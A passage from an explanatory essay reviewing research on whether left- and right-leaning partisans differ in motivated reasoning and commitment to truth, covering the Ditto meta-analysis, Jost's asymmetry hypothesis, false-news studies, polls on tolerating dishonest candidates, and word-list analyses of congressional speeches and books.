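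A team led by André Mata of the University of Lisbon tested whether such judgements about rivals are too harsh, and published its findings in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in 2026. *Voters vastly underestimate the open-mindedness of their political rivals* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the first two studies surveyed 198 people in Portugal and 402 in Sweden. Participants rated their own and other people's willingness to listen to contrary opinions. Across four studies with 1,320 people, they thought others were less open than those others said they were, according to RexMolón's *Los votantes subestiman la apertura mental de sus rivales políticos*. The error was greatest when they judged supporters of parties they disliked. People who learned that their rivals were more open than they had assumed became more willing to talk to them.

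The comparison depends on rivals' descriptions of themselves, so Stanovich's objection applies here too. In a hypothetical case where supporters of a party rate their own openness at 5 out of 7 and opponents rate them at 3, the opponents may be too cynical or the supporters too generous to themselves. An earlier set of seven studies with 2,614 adults found that people also underestimated how willing those who disagreed with them were to learn about opposing views, but the same question arises if willingness was self-reported.

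Coppock found that partisans usually move a little towards arguments they dislike. This supports the more hopeful reading without relying on people's own claims to be open-minded. Opponents would rarely notice such movement, because people seldom mention small changes in their views. Voters probably do underestimate their rivals, though perhaps by less than the self-ratings suggest.

Listening to the other side can also damage a person's reputation. In experiments described by Columbia Business School, participants thought less of a man when he was receptive to information from political opponents, but not when the same information came from his own party. Some people may therefore hide their interest in hearing the other side, which would make them seem more closed-minded to their opponents than they are.

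### What a better measure would need

In an anonymous survey, people can say they value evidence without giving up money, time or anyone's good opinion, so their answers can't show how much of these they would sacrifice for the truth.

In an ideological Turing test, people try to describe their opponents' beliefs accurately. Petrova (2026), in *Passing the ideological Turing test predicts lower political hostility*, reports that most people do this quite well. The test is harder to fake than a questionnaire, but it doesn't measure how much people value truth, since a lawyer can describe the other side's case perfectly without caring whether it is true.

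In Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017), most people on both sides of the same-sex marriage debate gave up a chance to win money to avoid hearing from the other side. This shows a real aversion, but they might have done the same to avoid a tedious neutral lecture. They were also avoiding opinions, which someone who cares about truth may reasonably expect to learn little from.

A better test would offer people a reliable answer at a price and compare what they pay on political and neutral topics. Suppose three people each see several claims that they think are 70% likely to be true, and can pay to find out. (The numbers are invented.)

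| Person | Agreement that evidence matters, from 1 to 7 | Pays to check a neutral claim | Pays to check a claim that suits her party | Pays to check a claim that hurts her party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 6.5 | 40 cents | 10 cents | 40 cents |
| Dina | 6.5 | 10 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Eve | 4.5 | 40 cents | 40 cents | 40 cents |

The questionnaire would give Carla and Dina the same score and Eve a lower one. Yet Eve gives up as much as anyone for the truth, whether or not her party is at stake. Dina gives up little for it on any subject. Carla gives up a lot, except when she might have to abandon a claim that helps her side.

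We need the neutral claim to interpret Carla's choices. If she had paid only 10 cents to check it, her 40 cents for the unwelcome claim would mean she was paying extra to check bad news, rather than avoiding a truth she would normally want.

The political and neutral claims would have to be equally uncertain and equally useful to know, so a claim about a medicine would be a poor comparison for one about a tax cut. Something like the latitude of the centre of the United States, which Thaler used, would be a better neutral comparison because it is of no more practical use to most people than the murder rate under Obama.

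## Whether left and right differ

Researchers have usually compared left and right by less direct methods. Some test whether one side judges the same evidence less fairly, some count the falsehoods each side believes, and others ask people how much evidence matters to them. These comparisons are easy to confuse, but a group can do badly on one and well on another. For example, someone surrounded by false stories will believe more of them than someone who rarely hears any, even if both are equally fair-minded.

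In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018) asked 951 visitors to a research website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Democrats and Republicans each thought it described the other side much better.

### Two hypotheses

The psychologist John Jost argues that conservatives are more prone to directional reasoning because conservatism attracts people with a strong need for closure, meaning that they dislike ambiguity and want a firm answer quickly. On his account, tradition and settled authority should appeal to such people, and they should also be quick to dismiss evidence that would unsettle their beliefs.

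*Political conservatism as motivated social cognition* (Jost et al., 2003) pooled 88 samples from 12 countries. Conservatism had a correlation of 0.26 with needs for order, structure and closure, and 0.34 with dogmatism and intolerance of ambiguity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A 2017 article by Jost, quoted in the blog post *Liberals and conservatives are not equivalently biased* (2017), reports similar links from 181 studies with over 130,000 participants, and higher cognitive reflection scores among liberals. *The Psychology of Left-Right Political Polarization* (Jost, Goya-Tocchetto and Kay, 2024) also describes left and right as differing in values and personality.

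The rival hypothesis is that both sides are about equally prone to motivated reasoning. Kahan thinks people bend evidence to keep their standing in a group, a motive that would apply to liberals as well as conservatives. Ditto and colleagues describe a version in which everyone defends their deepest commitments, but liberals and conservatives have different ones. Conservatives would then be more biased on some topics and liberals on others, and their overall bias would be roughly equal across many topics.

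Kahan also complains that studies supporting Jost's view often set the two sides unequal tasks. In *Not for All the Tea in China!*, Nam, Jost and Van Bavel asked Democrats to write essays comparing George W. Bush favourably to Obama, or Reagan to Clinton, and asked Republicans to do the reverse. More Democrats than Republicans agreed. In *Proof of ideologically motivated reasoning*, a post on the Cultural Cognition Project's blog, Kahan objects that nobody knows whether praising Bush is as painful for a Democrat as praising Obama is for a Republican. He compares the study to asking Southerners to run five miles and Northerners to do 50 sit-ups, then calling Southerners lazy when fewer of them agree.

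One side can look more biased than the other on the same task because the two sides held different beliefs beforehand. In *The Heart Trumps the Head*, a study of beliefs about who would win the 2016 election, Trump supporters seemed more swayed by what they wanted to happen than Clinton supporters did. But 279 participants supported Clinton and expected her to win, compared with 127 who supported Trump and expected him to win. Many of these participants were already certain, so good news couldn't make them more confident. Because more of them supported Clinton, her supporters looked less biased as a group.

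Kahan prefers experiments in which everyone judges the same thing. For *They Saw a Protest* (2012), he and his colleagues showed people a video of a demonstration. Half thought the protesters were opposing abortion outside a clinic, and half thought they were supporting gay rights outside a military recruitment centre. Both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to see peaceful advocacy if they liked the cause, and protesters screaming at frightened bystanders if they disliked it.

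### Fifty-one matched experiments

Ditto and colleagues set out to pool all the American experiments of this kind. They searched databases and asked other researchers for unpublished work, then sorted through more than 1,500 articles, chapters and dissertations. They included experiments that gave people closely matched information favouring either their own side or the other, recorded their politics, and asked them to judge that information. They excluded Taber and Lodge's work because its arguments for and against gun control differed in substance. They also excluded experiments that measured only people's opinion of the wider issue afterwards, since honest people with different prior beliefs will still disagree after reading the same study.

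Few of the original researchers had been interested in comparing left and right. Only 11 of the 48 qualifying articles gave enough detail to calculate each side's bias, so Ditto and colleagues asked the other authors for their data. They ended up with 51 experiments and 18,815 participants.

Bias here is the correlation between how favourably people judged information and whether it suited their side. It averaged 0.235 among liberals and 0.255 among conservatives. When the two sides were compared within each experiment, the average difference was 0.009, with a confidence interval from −0.020 to 0.038. The bias was modest on both sides, as correlations of this size explain only about 6% of the variation in people's judgements.

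| Topic | Experiments | Bias among liberals | Bias among conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital punishment | 6 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Presidential behaviour | 5 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Welfare | 4 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Environment | 4 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Abortion | 3 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Gun control | 3 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The differences between topics were not statistically significant, but there were so few experiments on each topic that only a large difference would have reached significance. How experimenters sorted people into left and right may have mattered more. In experiments that sorted people by general ideology, liberals showed slightly more bias than conservatives (0.30 against 0.22). Conservatives showed much more (0.42 against 0.17) when people were sorted by their position on the issue itself, but only five experiments did this, and four of them were about capital punishment.

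Results varied widely between experiments. Seven found significantly more bias among conservatives, three among liberals, and 41 found no significant difference. Kahan had written that every matched experiment he knew of found equal bias, but three of the seven that found more among conservatives were later experiments by his own group. In the handgun experiment, for example, the bias was 0.07 among liberals and 0.35 among conservatives. In a gun control experiment by MacCoun and Paletz (2009), by contrast, liberals showed the usual bias, while conservatives judged uncongenial evidence more favourably than congenial evidence. Ditto and colleagues estimate that the true difference in any one study could plausibly be as large as 0.175 in either direction, so their average is a poor guide to which side will be more biased in a particular dispute.

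### The charge of false equivalence

In *False Equivalence*, Jost and Jonathan Baron, who coined the term "actively open-minded thinking", rejected the conclusion. They argued that the original researchers had chosen topics and materials that avoided differences between liberals and conservatives. A researcher who wants to demonstrate partisan bias will naturally pick an issue on which both sides feel strongly. If conservatives are more biased on other issues, averaging such experiments would miss the difference.

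Ditto and the same team replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that the topics included abortion, guns, immigration, health care and global warming, which are not marginal issues. They also pointed out that equally strong preferences need not produce equal bias. Democrats might judge a welfare policy by its contents while Republicans went by the party label, even if both were equally fond of their parties. Most of the researchers weren't comparing left and right, so they had little reason to steer the result.

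Ditto's answer works if the aim is to compare dispositions, because a fair comparison has to give both sides something to be biased about. It doesn't show which side is more biased in politics as a whole. To find that out, researchers would have to list all political topics and sample from them. Baron and Jost recommended using a large enough sample of topics, but Ditto doubts that researchers could agree on the list.

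Baron and Jost also said that the experiments don't measure irrational bias, because it is "perfectly rational to evaluate new information on the basis of prior beliefs". Ditto replied that Bayes's rule leaves open how to judge the strength of new evidence. People who judged every study only by whether it matched their beliefs could never discover that they were wrong. Ditto's team described results like theirs to 401 people on Mechanical Turk, and over 90% called them bias.

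Baron and Jost have the stronger argument here. Anna and Ben honestly gave the same study different ratings, and a show of hands can't prove them wrong. Ditto's reply is stronger for judgements where priors seem irrelevant, such as whether an ambiguous mark on a ballot counts as a vote. But in his own meta-analysis, the ballot experiment he cites had a bias of only 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. His other two examples, judgements of dirty campaign tricks and of the protest video, showed clear bias (0.19 and 0.37).

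Two groups can show equal bias for different reasons. Suppose liberals are 80% sure of their view and conservatives are 60% sure of theirs. (These numbers are invented, and the other assumptions are the ones used for Anna and Ben.) An honest liberal would give a study that supports their view a 60% chance of being sound and one that contradicts it a 34% chance, a gap of about 25 points. An honest conservative would give 54% and 46%, a gap of 8 points. If an experiment found gaps of 25 points on both sides, priors would fully explain the liberals' gap but leave about 17 points of the conservatives' gap unexplained. If the levels of certainty were reversed, the unexplained 17 points would be in the liberals' gap. The meta-analysis compares only the total gaps, so it can't show that both sides have equally strong directional goals.

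Finally, Baron and Jost argued that it makes no sense to discuss bias without a standard of accuracy, and that liberals currently show more of the virtues of good reasoning. Ditto distinguishes the accuracy of a belief from how a person arrived at it. Liberals could hold more accurate beliefs because their news sources are more accurate, even if they reason no better than conservatives. He is right, as the swing in the crime polls after the change of president illustrates.

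### Whether a need for certainty makes people biased

Jost's argument holds only if conservatives have a greater need for certainty and people with a greater need for certainty are more biased. In *Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Guay and Johnston (2022) set out to explain how the two sides could seem equally biased if they differ in this need.

In one of Guay and Johnston's experiments, participants read a table of Kahan's numbers, presented as data on abortion, gun control, immigration or the minimum wage. In another, they judged whether a study had a large enough sample and whether its evidence supported a causal claim. Guay and Johnston also measured need for closure, openness to experience and basic values. Participants showed the usual bias, with odds of reading the table correctly about 1.9 times as high when the answer suited their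 position. But there was "little evidence for the asymmetry hypothesis", and people with a greater need for certainty were no more biased.

Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues (2023), in *A Replication of Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, reran the analysis to see whether something had hidden a real difference. Democrats got 43% of the numeracy questions right and Republicans 44%, so there was little sign that conservatives were worse at arithmetic, which could have obscured their bias. Changing the control variables or looking only at people whose ideology matched their party made little difference to the results. When Briggs and colleagues tested each personality measure separately, two of the 27 tests they report were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. The only mistake they found was that the codebook listed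 some answers in the wrong order.

A weak effect could still exist. Suppose the need for closure has a correlation of 0.1 with bias. Multiplying this by 0.26, its correlation with conservatism in Jost's meta-analysis, would give conservatism a correlation of 0.026 with bias by this route. Even 51 experiments can't rule out a difference of roughly that size. So Jost could be right about personality, and the resulting difference in bias could be too small to matter much.

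Ditto has since moved away from the argument over rationality. In *Partisan Bias in Political Judgment* (*Annual Review of Psychology*), Ditto, Celniker and colleagues (2024) accept that both motives and ordinary reasoning contribute to partisan bias. They want researchers to measure what predicts the bias instead of trying to decide whether it is irrational. They would judge political thinking by its practical results for individuals and for democracy, which depend partly on what people hear as well as on how fairly they weigh it.

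### Who believes more false news

In American data, conservatives believe and share more false news than liberals do. Garrett and Bond (2021) tracked people's beliefs about widely shared political stories over six months and found that conservatives were worse at telling true from false. Mosleh and colleagues (2024) found that conservatives on Twitter shared more links to low-quality news sites.

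These findings need not mean that conservatives care less about accuracy. *Susceptibility of conservatives to political misperceptions*, which sets out Garrett and Bond's research, explains that if the best-known falsehoods mostly favour one group, that group will make more mistakes than an equally biased one.

Suppose that people on both sides believe 65% of true stories that suit them and 35% of true stories that don't. They also believe 50% of false stories that suit them and 20% of those that don't. Now suppose that 100 true and 100 false stories are circulating. Of the true ones, 70 suit liberals and 30 suit conservatives, while for the false ones it is the other way round. (All the numbers are invented.)

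| Group | True stories believed | False stories believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.65 × 70 + 0.35 × 30 = 56 | 0.5 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 29 | 27 |
| Conservatives | 0.65 × 30 + 0.35 × 70 = 44 | 0.5 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 41 | 3 |

Liberals look far better at telling true from false, although both groups treat the news in exactly the same way.

The real supply of fake news has been lopsided too. Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, cites an estimate that over 90% of articles on fake news sites before the 2016 election favoured Trump. But supply can follow demand. He also recounts how Macedonian teenagers who invented stories came to write for Trump supporters because stories for Bernie Sanders supporters did less well. That could mean that Trump supporters were more gullible, or that they were more numerous or more active on Facebook.

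Party leaders also spread false claims, as Trump did when he said that the 2020 election had been stolen. A Democrat who trusted her party's leaders as much as Trump's supporters trusted him would have correctly believed that Biden had won, because her leaders said so.

People also disagree about who should decide what is false. A conservative who distrusts fact-checkers has less reason to change her mind when they reject a story, and she may think researchers who rely on them have judged her unfairly. Mosleh and colleagues addressed this by also using ratings of news sites from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and from Republicans alone. Conservatives still shared more from low-rated sites than liberals did, so liberal bias among fact-checkers can't fully explain the difference. The supply of stories that suit each side's views could still explain a large part of it.

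Whether a study finds a difference can depend on which headlines it uses. In one experiment by Pennycook and Rand, Clinton supporters were better than Trump supporters at judging the accuracy of 24 headlines. Clemm von Hohenberg reanalysed the data 500 times, each time with a random 16 of the headlines that kept the original balance between true and false and between the parties. Clinton supporters did significantly better in only 49.2% of these analyses.

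In his own study, Clemm von Hohenberg asked 1,393 Americans to judge the accuracy of political news items. He drew 80 items at random, half from Google News and half from three fact-checking sites; 49 were true and 31 were false. Conservatives were worse than liberals at telling true from false, but liberals were more biased. Their belief in both true and false items depended more on whether the item suited their side. Both differences were modest.

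This study comes closest to the broader sample that Baron and Jost asked for, and its result on bias contradicted their view. But the congenial and uncongenial items were different stories, so we can't tell whether liberals were less fair or had better reasons to believe the stories that suited them. The group that made more mistakes also showed less bias, so counting mistakes is a poor way to measure bias.

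### How much each side says evidence matters

People on the right also tend to express a slightly weaker preference for evidence over intuition. In Huttunen and Lewandowsky's fourth experiment, with about 550 people in Britain, this preference correlated at −0.22 with right-wing views. Of two participants picked at random, the one further to the right would have the lower score roughly 57% of the time. Recruiting equal numbers from each side probably left fewer people in the middle than in a normal sample and made the correlation look stronger.

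A person who trusts her intuition may want the truth as much as anyone and think that her gut is the best way to find it. She would then have what Kunda calls an accuracy goal, but a poor method. Some people may also take the word "evidence" to mean whatever universities and government agencies say. A conservative who thinks those institutions are against him may then be less willing to endorse it, and a liberal may be more willing.

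Huttunen and Lewandowsky's participants also said how acceptable they found Mr Smith's behaviour. Their politics helped predict how far they tolerated his inciting violence and expanding his power, but made no significant difference to how far they tolerated his dishonesty. This is weak evidence that left and right have equal standards, because participants were answering from someone else's point of view. But if the right cared much less about truth, we would most expect to see a difference in how far participants tolerated dishonesty.

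Kim and colleagues found that voters in both parties relax their standards for real politicians on their own side. *Partisan or Principled?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for violations of democratic norms, based on two experiments with 2,352 people. Both Democrats and Republicans tend to tolerate violations more when their own party benefits, though not always to the same degree, even when the stakes appear identical. Breaking a democratic norm often involves no lie, so a larger double standard in one party doesn't show that it values truth less.

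### Evidence from outside the United States

Jost's theory concerns conservatism in general, so it should hold in other countries. Ditto cites research by Thorisdottir and colleagues (2007) and Malka and colleagues (2014) showing that people with strong needs for security and certainty tend to be on the left in formerly Communist countries, where the left was the established order until recently. If these needs made people biased, we would expect more bias on the left in those countries and on the right in Western ones. Even in the West, these needs are linked more reliably to social conservatism than to economic conservatism, so they may tell us little about someone who mainly wants lower taxes. Bakker and co-authors, in *A critical evaluation and research agenda*, go further and question how strong the evidence is for psychological differences between left and right.

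*Does truth matter to voters?*, an Australian experiment on corrections, found no sign that right-wing participants clung to false beliefs more than left-wing ones. If anything, left-wing participants looked more biased at the start, since they were more willing to believe statements by the politician they preferred. This may only be because people on both sides found the Labor leader, Bill Shorten, more credible than the conservative prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull. The fact-checks were also unlikely to challenge strong beliefs, so participants had little reason to be defensive.

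Gustafsson and colleagues' British experiment on prayer rooms offers at most weak support for Jost. People who scored high on right-wing authoritarianism were more biased than low scorers before they got any help, but the groups were so small that chance could easily have produced the difference. The scale also measures authoritarian attitudes rather than conservatism, and Ditto and colleagues excluded studies that used only scales of this kind.

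The difference in sharing seems to hold more consistently across countries. Mosleh and colleagues also found a link between conservatism and sharing low-quality news in data from 16 countries. As in the United States, the link could reflect what news was available to share.

### The politics of the researchers

Most social psychologists are liberals, and Duarte, Crawford and colleagues argue that the field would do better research if it were more politically diverse. Ditto lists some reasons for concern. In a large sample of research summaries, psychologists described conservatives more negatively than liberals. In a 1975 experiment, liberal psychologists thought more highly of a manuscript when its results favoured a left-wing group. In a survey, most social psychologists said they would discriminate against conservatives at least somewhat when hiring colleagues or reviewing papers.

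Researchers like these might choose topics that make conservatives look bad, or fail to notice when liberals are being unfair. The meta-analysis would then underestimate liberal bias. Baron and Jost worry about the opposite error, that psychologists anxious to appear even-handed play down real differences. Ditto accepts that this could happen too.

The nine unpublished experiments in the meta-analysis showed slightly more bias among conservatives than among liberals, a difference of 0.054, while the published experiments showed almost no difference. Neither figure was significantly different from zero. This is some evidence that researchers were not hiding results that embarrassed liberals, since we would then expect more liberal bias in the unpublished experiments than in the published ones. Most of the original researchers had also never calculated the difference between left and right,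 so it is unlikely to have influenced what they published.

This check can't detect a slanted choice of topics, and it doesn't help with questionnaires, where a single word can bias the result. Religious Americans tend to be conservative, so the wording that Stanovich and Toplak criticised in their own questionnaire could also make conservatives seem to value evidence less than they do.

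## Whether commitment to truth has declined, and whether polarisation is a cause

Most experiments on partisan bias were run only once, so they can't show whether people used to care more about the truth. Finding a decline requires using the same measure at two dates, which researchers have rarely done. The most striking pair of polls suggests that Republicans became far more tolerant of lying in under three years. Members of Congress have used evidence-based language less since the 1970s, but belief in conspiracy theories has hardly grown.

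### Voting for a candidate who would lie

In July 2015, a Fox News poll asked American voters about a presidential candidate they mostly agreed with who "is less than honest and would lie to cover up the truth". According to Public Opinion Strategies' *Who cares if Presidential candidates are honest?*, 21% would still vote for that candidate, while 70% called the dishonesty a deal breaker. In March 2018, a Salt Lake City newspaper repeated the question and added one about a dishonest candidate for governor. Deseret News' *The astonishing revelation about Republicans and lying* (2018) gives the results.

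| Would still vote for the candidate | President, July 2015 | President, March 2018 | Governor, March 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 12% | 55% | 29% |
| Democrats | 32% | 30% | 29% |

Fox News polls of that period, such as Fox News (2014) and Fox News (2018), interviewed registered voters by telephone, while Deseret News used an online survey of 1,000 adults, run by Y2 Analytics and YouGov. People may admit to an embarrassing view more readily online than to an interviewer. But Democrats gave almost the same answers in both polls, despite the change of method. That change could explain the 43-point rise among Republicans only if they were far more embarrassed than Democrats to give their view by telephone.

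A more likely explanation is that people had a different politician in mind. In July 2015, Hillary Clinton may well have been the presidential candidate whom voters most suspected of lying. The Washington Times (2015) reported a Fox News poll from that month in which 58% of voters thought her natural instincts leaned towards hiding the truth. By 2018, most people would have thought of Donald Trump. A Republican who called lying a deal breaker would therefore have been condemning an opponent in 2015 but her own president in 2018.

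If that were the full explanation, Democrats should have become much stricter by 2018, but their figure fell by only two points. The change of method could have hidden a larger fall. For illustration, if answering online raised everyone's figure by 10 points, Democrats would really have become 12 points stricter and Republicans 33 points more lenient.

Republicans were 26 points less willing to excuse dishonesty in a governor than in a president, and no more willing than Democrats to excuse it in a governor, which suggests they had not simply stopped caring about honesty. Political scientists consulted by Deseret News attributed the difference to Trump. But the 2015 poll didn't ask about governors, so the 29% of Republicans who would accept a dishonest one could itself be an increase. If the figure had been 12% in 2015, a general loosening of standards would account for 17 points of the 43-point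 rise. Nobody seems to have repeated either question since 2018, so we don't know whether the change lasted.

TheBlaze (2018) reports a poll on how important it is for a president to provide moral leadership. Over this longer comparison, both parties changed their standards, in opposite directions.

| Called it "very important" | When Bill Clinton was president | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 86% | 63% |
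| Democrats | 64% | 77% |

Moral leadership covers adultery as well as lying, so people's views on it are a rough measure of how much they care about truth. Still, a general loss of interest in morality would not have made Democrats stricter. Each party apparently holds the other side's president to a higher standard than its own.

Almost everybody approves of honesty when pollsters don't ask them to give something up for it. Before the 2016 election, 95% of Democrats and 97% of Republicans called honesty important in the next president, according to Washington Free Beacon's *95 Percent of Registered Voters Deem It Important*. Ten months after more than half of Republicans had said they would vote for a liar, Pew Research Center's *Partisans agree political leaders should be honest and ethical* (2019) still found that the parties agreed leaders should be honest.

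People also rank honesty differently when the candidates change. PolitiFact notes that voters in a Quinnipiac University poll named honesty the most important quality in July 2015, but by September 2016 it had dropped to third. More than six in ten Americans thought neither Clinton nor Trump was honest, so many voters could not choose between them on honesty.

Many Republicans supported Trump believing he was honest. In August 2017, 71% of Republicans told Pew Research Center that "honest" described him very or fairly well. By 2024, polls suggested that Republicans had become more willing to accept what Trump said, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trump's untruths pile up. Biden gets facts wrong too. Do voters care?* (2024). That would be a change in their beliefs, which doesn't necessarily mean that their standards for honesty had changed.

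### Evidence and intuition in Congress

Polls on lying cover only a few years, but congressional speeches allow a much longer comparison. In *Computational analysis of US congressional speeches reveals a shift*, Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues (2025) scored 8.4 million speeches from 1879 to 2022 on how strongly their language suggested evidence or intuition.

They began with two lists of words. One has 49 words that suggest evidence, such as "fact", "proof" and "statistics", and the other has 35 that suggest intuition, such as "guess", "believe" and "gut". Counting only these words would miss speeches that make the same kind of argument in other terms. The researchers therefore used a program that represents each word as 300 numbers, chosen so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. They averaged the numbers for each list, did the same for each passage of a speech, and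 calculated how similar the passage was to each list. After adjusting for length and putting both similarities on a common scale, they subtracted one from the other:

score = similarity to evidence words − similarity to intuition words.

If a passage is 0.2 standard deviations closer to the evidence words than the average passage, and 0.7 closer to the intuition words, its score is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. The score is negative even though the speaker used more evidence-based language than average. A score of zero means that the passage has the same balance as the average passage since 1879, not that the speaker relied equally on evidence and intuition.

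The score stayed fairly stable until the 1940s, apart from dips in 1899–1901 and 1933–1935. It then rose to a peak of 0.36 in the 1975–1976 session, more than two standard deviations above the historical average. Since then it has fallen by about 0.03 per two-year session, to its lowest level in the period.

Both parties followed this path, and their scores are correlated at 0.78. They diverged somewhat in 2021–2022, when the median was −0.44 for Democrats and −0.75 for Republicans. The decline had begun decades before Trump or social media.

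Aroyehun and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the trend. It looked much the same when they gave every topic equal weight, so a shift in Congress from technical subjects to more emotional ones doesn't explain it. Nor do changes in the meaning of words, because the trend remained when they trained the program separately on different periods.

They also had 156 people rate 592 excerpts. Given one excerpt that these people considered evidence-based and one that they considered intuition-based, the score ranked the two correctly 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 90% or more for the five decades from 1959, so the fall since the 1970s is probably a real change in how members talk. Accuracy was only about 60% for some of the decades around 1900, which makes it risky to say that Congress now sounds less evidence-based than it did then. For the years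 from 2019 it was 74%, based on only 32 excerpts, so the size of the recent Republican drop is also uncertain.

### Speeches and polarisation

The researchers measured polarisation by the distance between the parties' voting records in Congress. Members used less evidence-based language in sessions when the parties voted further apart (correlation −0.62). Polarisation helped to predict the language score even after the researchers accounted for the previous session's score, but the language score did not help to predict polarisation. Polarisation may therefore affect language more than language affects polarisation. But adding polarisation to the model raised the share of variation it explained only from 86% to 87%.

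Any two things that have changed steadily since the 1970s will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other. The language score correlated even more strongly (−0.95) with the share of income going to the richest 1% in the following session. Aroyehun and colleagues say that their findings don't establish causes, and they suggest several other influences on how members speak. Party leaders control who speaks on the floor. The television channel C-SPAN began to broadcast the House in 1979 and the Senate in 1986, soon after the peak, which gave members a reason to perform for voters.

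The word lists may also have created part of the correlation. The intuition list includes "lie", "fake", "propaganda", "dishonest" and "mislead", so accusing an opponent of lying about the unemployment figures moves a senator's speech towards the intuition end of the scale, even though the accusation is about accuracy. As the parties grew more hostile, their members presumably made more accusations like this, which would lower the score even if they respected evidence as much as before. The human raters' agreement with the score doesn't rule this out, because raters would correctly see that a bare accusation contains no evidence.

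### Tweets by members of Congress

*From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2023) used a similar method on about four million tweets by members of Congress from 2011 to 2022, but scored fact-speaking (honesty as accuracy) separately from belief-speaking (honesty as sincerity). The table shows how much each changed between the first and last years, on a scale from −1 to 1.

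| Kind of language | Change among Democrats | Change among Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-speaking | +0.048 | +0.052 |
| Fact-speaking | +0.036 | +0.035 |

Both kinds of language became more common in both parties, especially after the 2016 election. Lasser and colleagues suggest that politicians were arguing more about fake news, with some making dubious claims and others correcting them. If they had subtracted one score from the other, as in the study of speeches, they might have reported a decline in evidence-based language even though members were using more of it.

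They then rated the websites that members linked to, using trust scores out of 100 from the company NewsGuard. Tweets with more belief-speaking linked to less trustworthy sites among Republicans, but not among Democrats. Tweets with more fact-speaking linked to more trustworthy sites in both parties. This association was stronger among Republicans, whose sources were nearly as trustworthy as Democrats' when their tweets used fact-speaking.

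The difference between the parties is less clear than this suggests. When the researchers used another list of trustworthy sites, belief-speaking was also associated with lower-quality sources among Democrats, though more weakly. The same was true when they scored the text of the linked articles instead of the tweets. The NewsGuard ratings also covered only 20% to 60% of the links, depending on the year.

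The size of the effect is uncertain too. Lasser and colleagues report that 10% more belief-speaking among Republicans went with a trust score 12.8 points lower on a 100-point scale. But their published coefficient is −0.128, with trust rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Unless they also rescaled the language score, a rise of 0.1 in belief-speaking would go with a trust score only about 1.3 points lower.

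The link also doesn't show that thinking of honesty as sincerity leads politicians to share bad sources. Tweets with more belief-speaking were also more negative in tone, and the researchers' analysis tended to support the explanation that Republicans were trying to disparage Democrats. A politician looking for negative material about her opponents would find plenty on less trustworthy sites, so she could end up using emotional language and sharing a poor source whatever she thinks honesty means.

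### Whether words reveal a commitment to truth

The speech and tweet scores measure how politicians present their claims, which may have little to do with how they reached them. Neither study checked whether members' own statements were true, so a politician who said that the statistics prove crime is rising would be scored as using evidence-based language even if the statistics showed it falling.

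The cognitive scientist Simon DeDeo, in *Using big data to track major shifts in human cognition* (2022), gives the example of the officials who planned the Vietnam War and were eager to justify it in scientific and logical language. After the secret record of their decisions became public, the philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that they had often made the decisions first and invented the reasons afterwards. These officials would have scored very well for evidence-based language, so the peak in the mid-1970s may partly reflect a period when politicians had to sound like experts.

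The scores still have some value, because a member who cites figures gives opponents something to check, unlike one who appeals to intuition. If fewer members offer evidence in debates, that is a loss for citizens, even if politicians were never especially devoted to the truth.

Politicians' language is a poor guide to citizens' values. Evidence-based language in Congress had been declining for about 40 years by 2015, when only 12% of Republicans said they would vote for a candidate who lied. Their tolerance of lying then jumped within three years. If the language of Congress had gradually lowered voters' standards, we would expect their tolerance to have risen gradually too.

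Politicians may influence how citizens talk, though. *When Congress moves from evidence to intuition*, an article by a member of the research team, describes a study of replies to politicians on Twitter. Citizens tended to reply in the same kind of language the politician had used, whether factual language or the language of sincerity. This happened even when the same citizen replied to the same politician on different occasions. These citizens can hardly have changed how much they valued truth from one conversation to the next, so their choice of words seems to have depended on the conversation they were in.

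The same article gives an example of a low-scoring speech, in which a member dismisses an opponent's complaint about wheat prices as "nothing but the wail of the old standpatter", meaning someone who resists change. The speaker might have chosen this insult despite having good figures on the price of wheat.

### The dispute over words in books

*The rise and fall of rationality in language* (Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in Google Books, a huge collection of scanned books. Words associated with fact-based argument became steadily more common after 1850, while emotional words became less common. Both trends reversed in the 1980s, and the reversal sped up around 2007. DeDeo describes the change as extraordinarily large. Rationality words outnumbered intuition words by about three to one in 1980, but the two were roughly equal 40 years later.

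DeDeo then applied almost the same word lists to four newspapers. All four showed the long rise, but the fall was less consistent. Use of the words peaked around 1980 in The New York Times, as it did in books, and in the 1950s in The Guardian. It peaked around the 1980s in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and the Santa Fe New Mexican, and then declined only a little. DeDeo found that the decline did not accelerate after 2000, which counts against the idea that social media brought on a "post-truth" era.

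The mix of books in Google Books may itself have changed. The collection counts each book once, however many people read it. A new academic field could raise the share of words like "conclude" without affecting what most people read, and a boom in self-help books could lower it. Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues used the same collection to study negative patterns of thought. In *Reply to Schmidt et al* (2021), they answered a related criticism by saying that they followed each phrase over time and did not compare phrases with one another. But this method doesn't help if the mix of books is changing too.

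Writers may also have become less formal. The linguist Kun Sun argued that the spread of everyday, speech-like language explains the pattern better than a decline in rationality. Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues object in *Reply to Sun* (2022) that formal words began to decline at the end of the Second World War, much earlier than the reversal they had found. But they concede that several changes probably happened at once, and they leave open how best to describe the one they found. The words that followed their trend most closely include "dream" and "incredible", while "statement" and "annual" moved the other way. A writer could probably use "annual" less often without caring less about truth.

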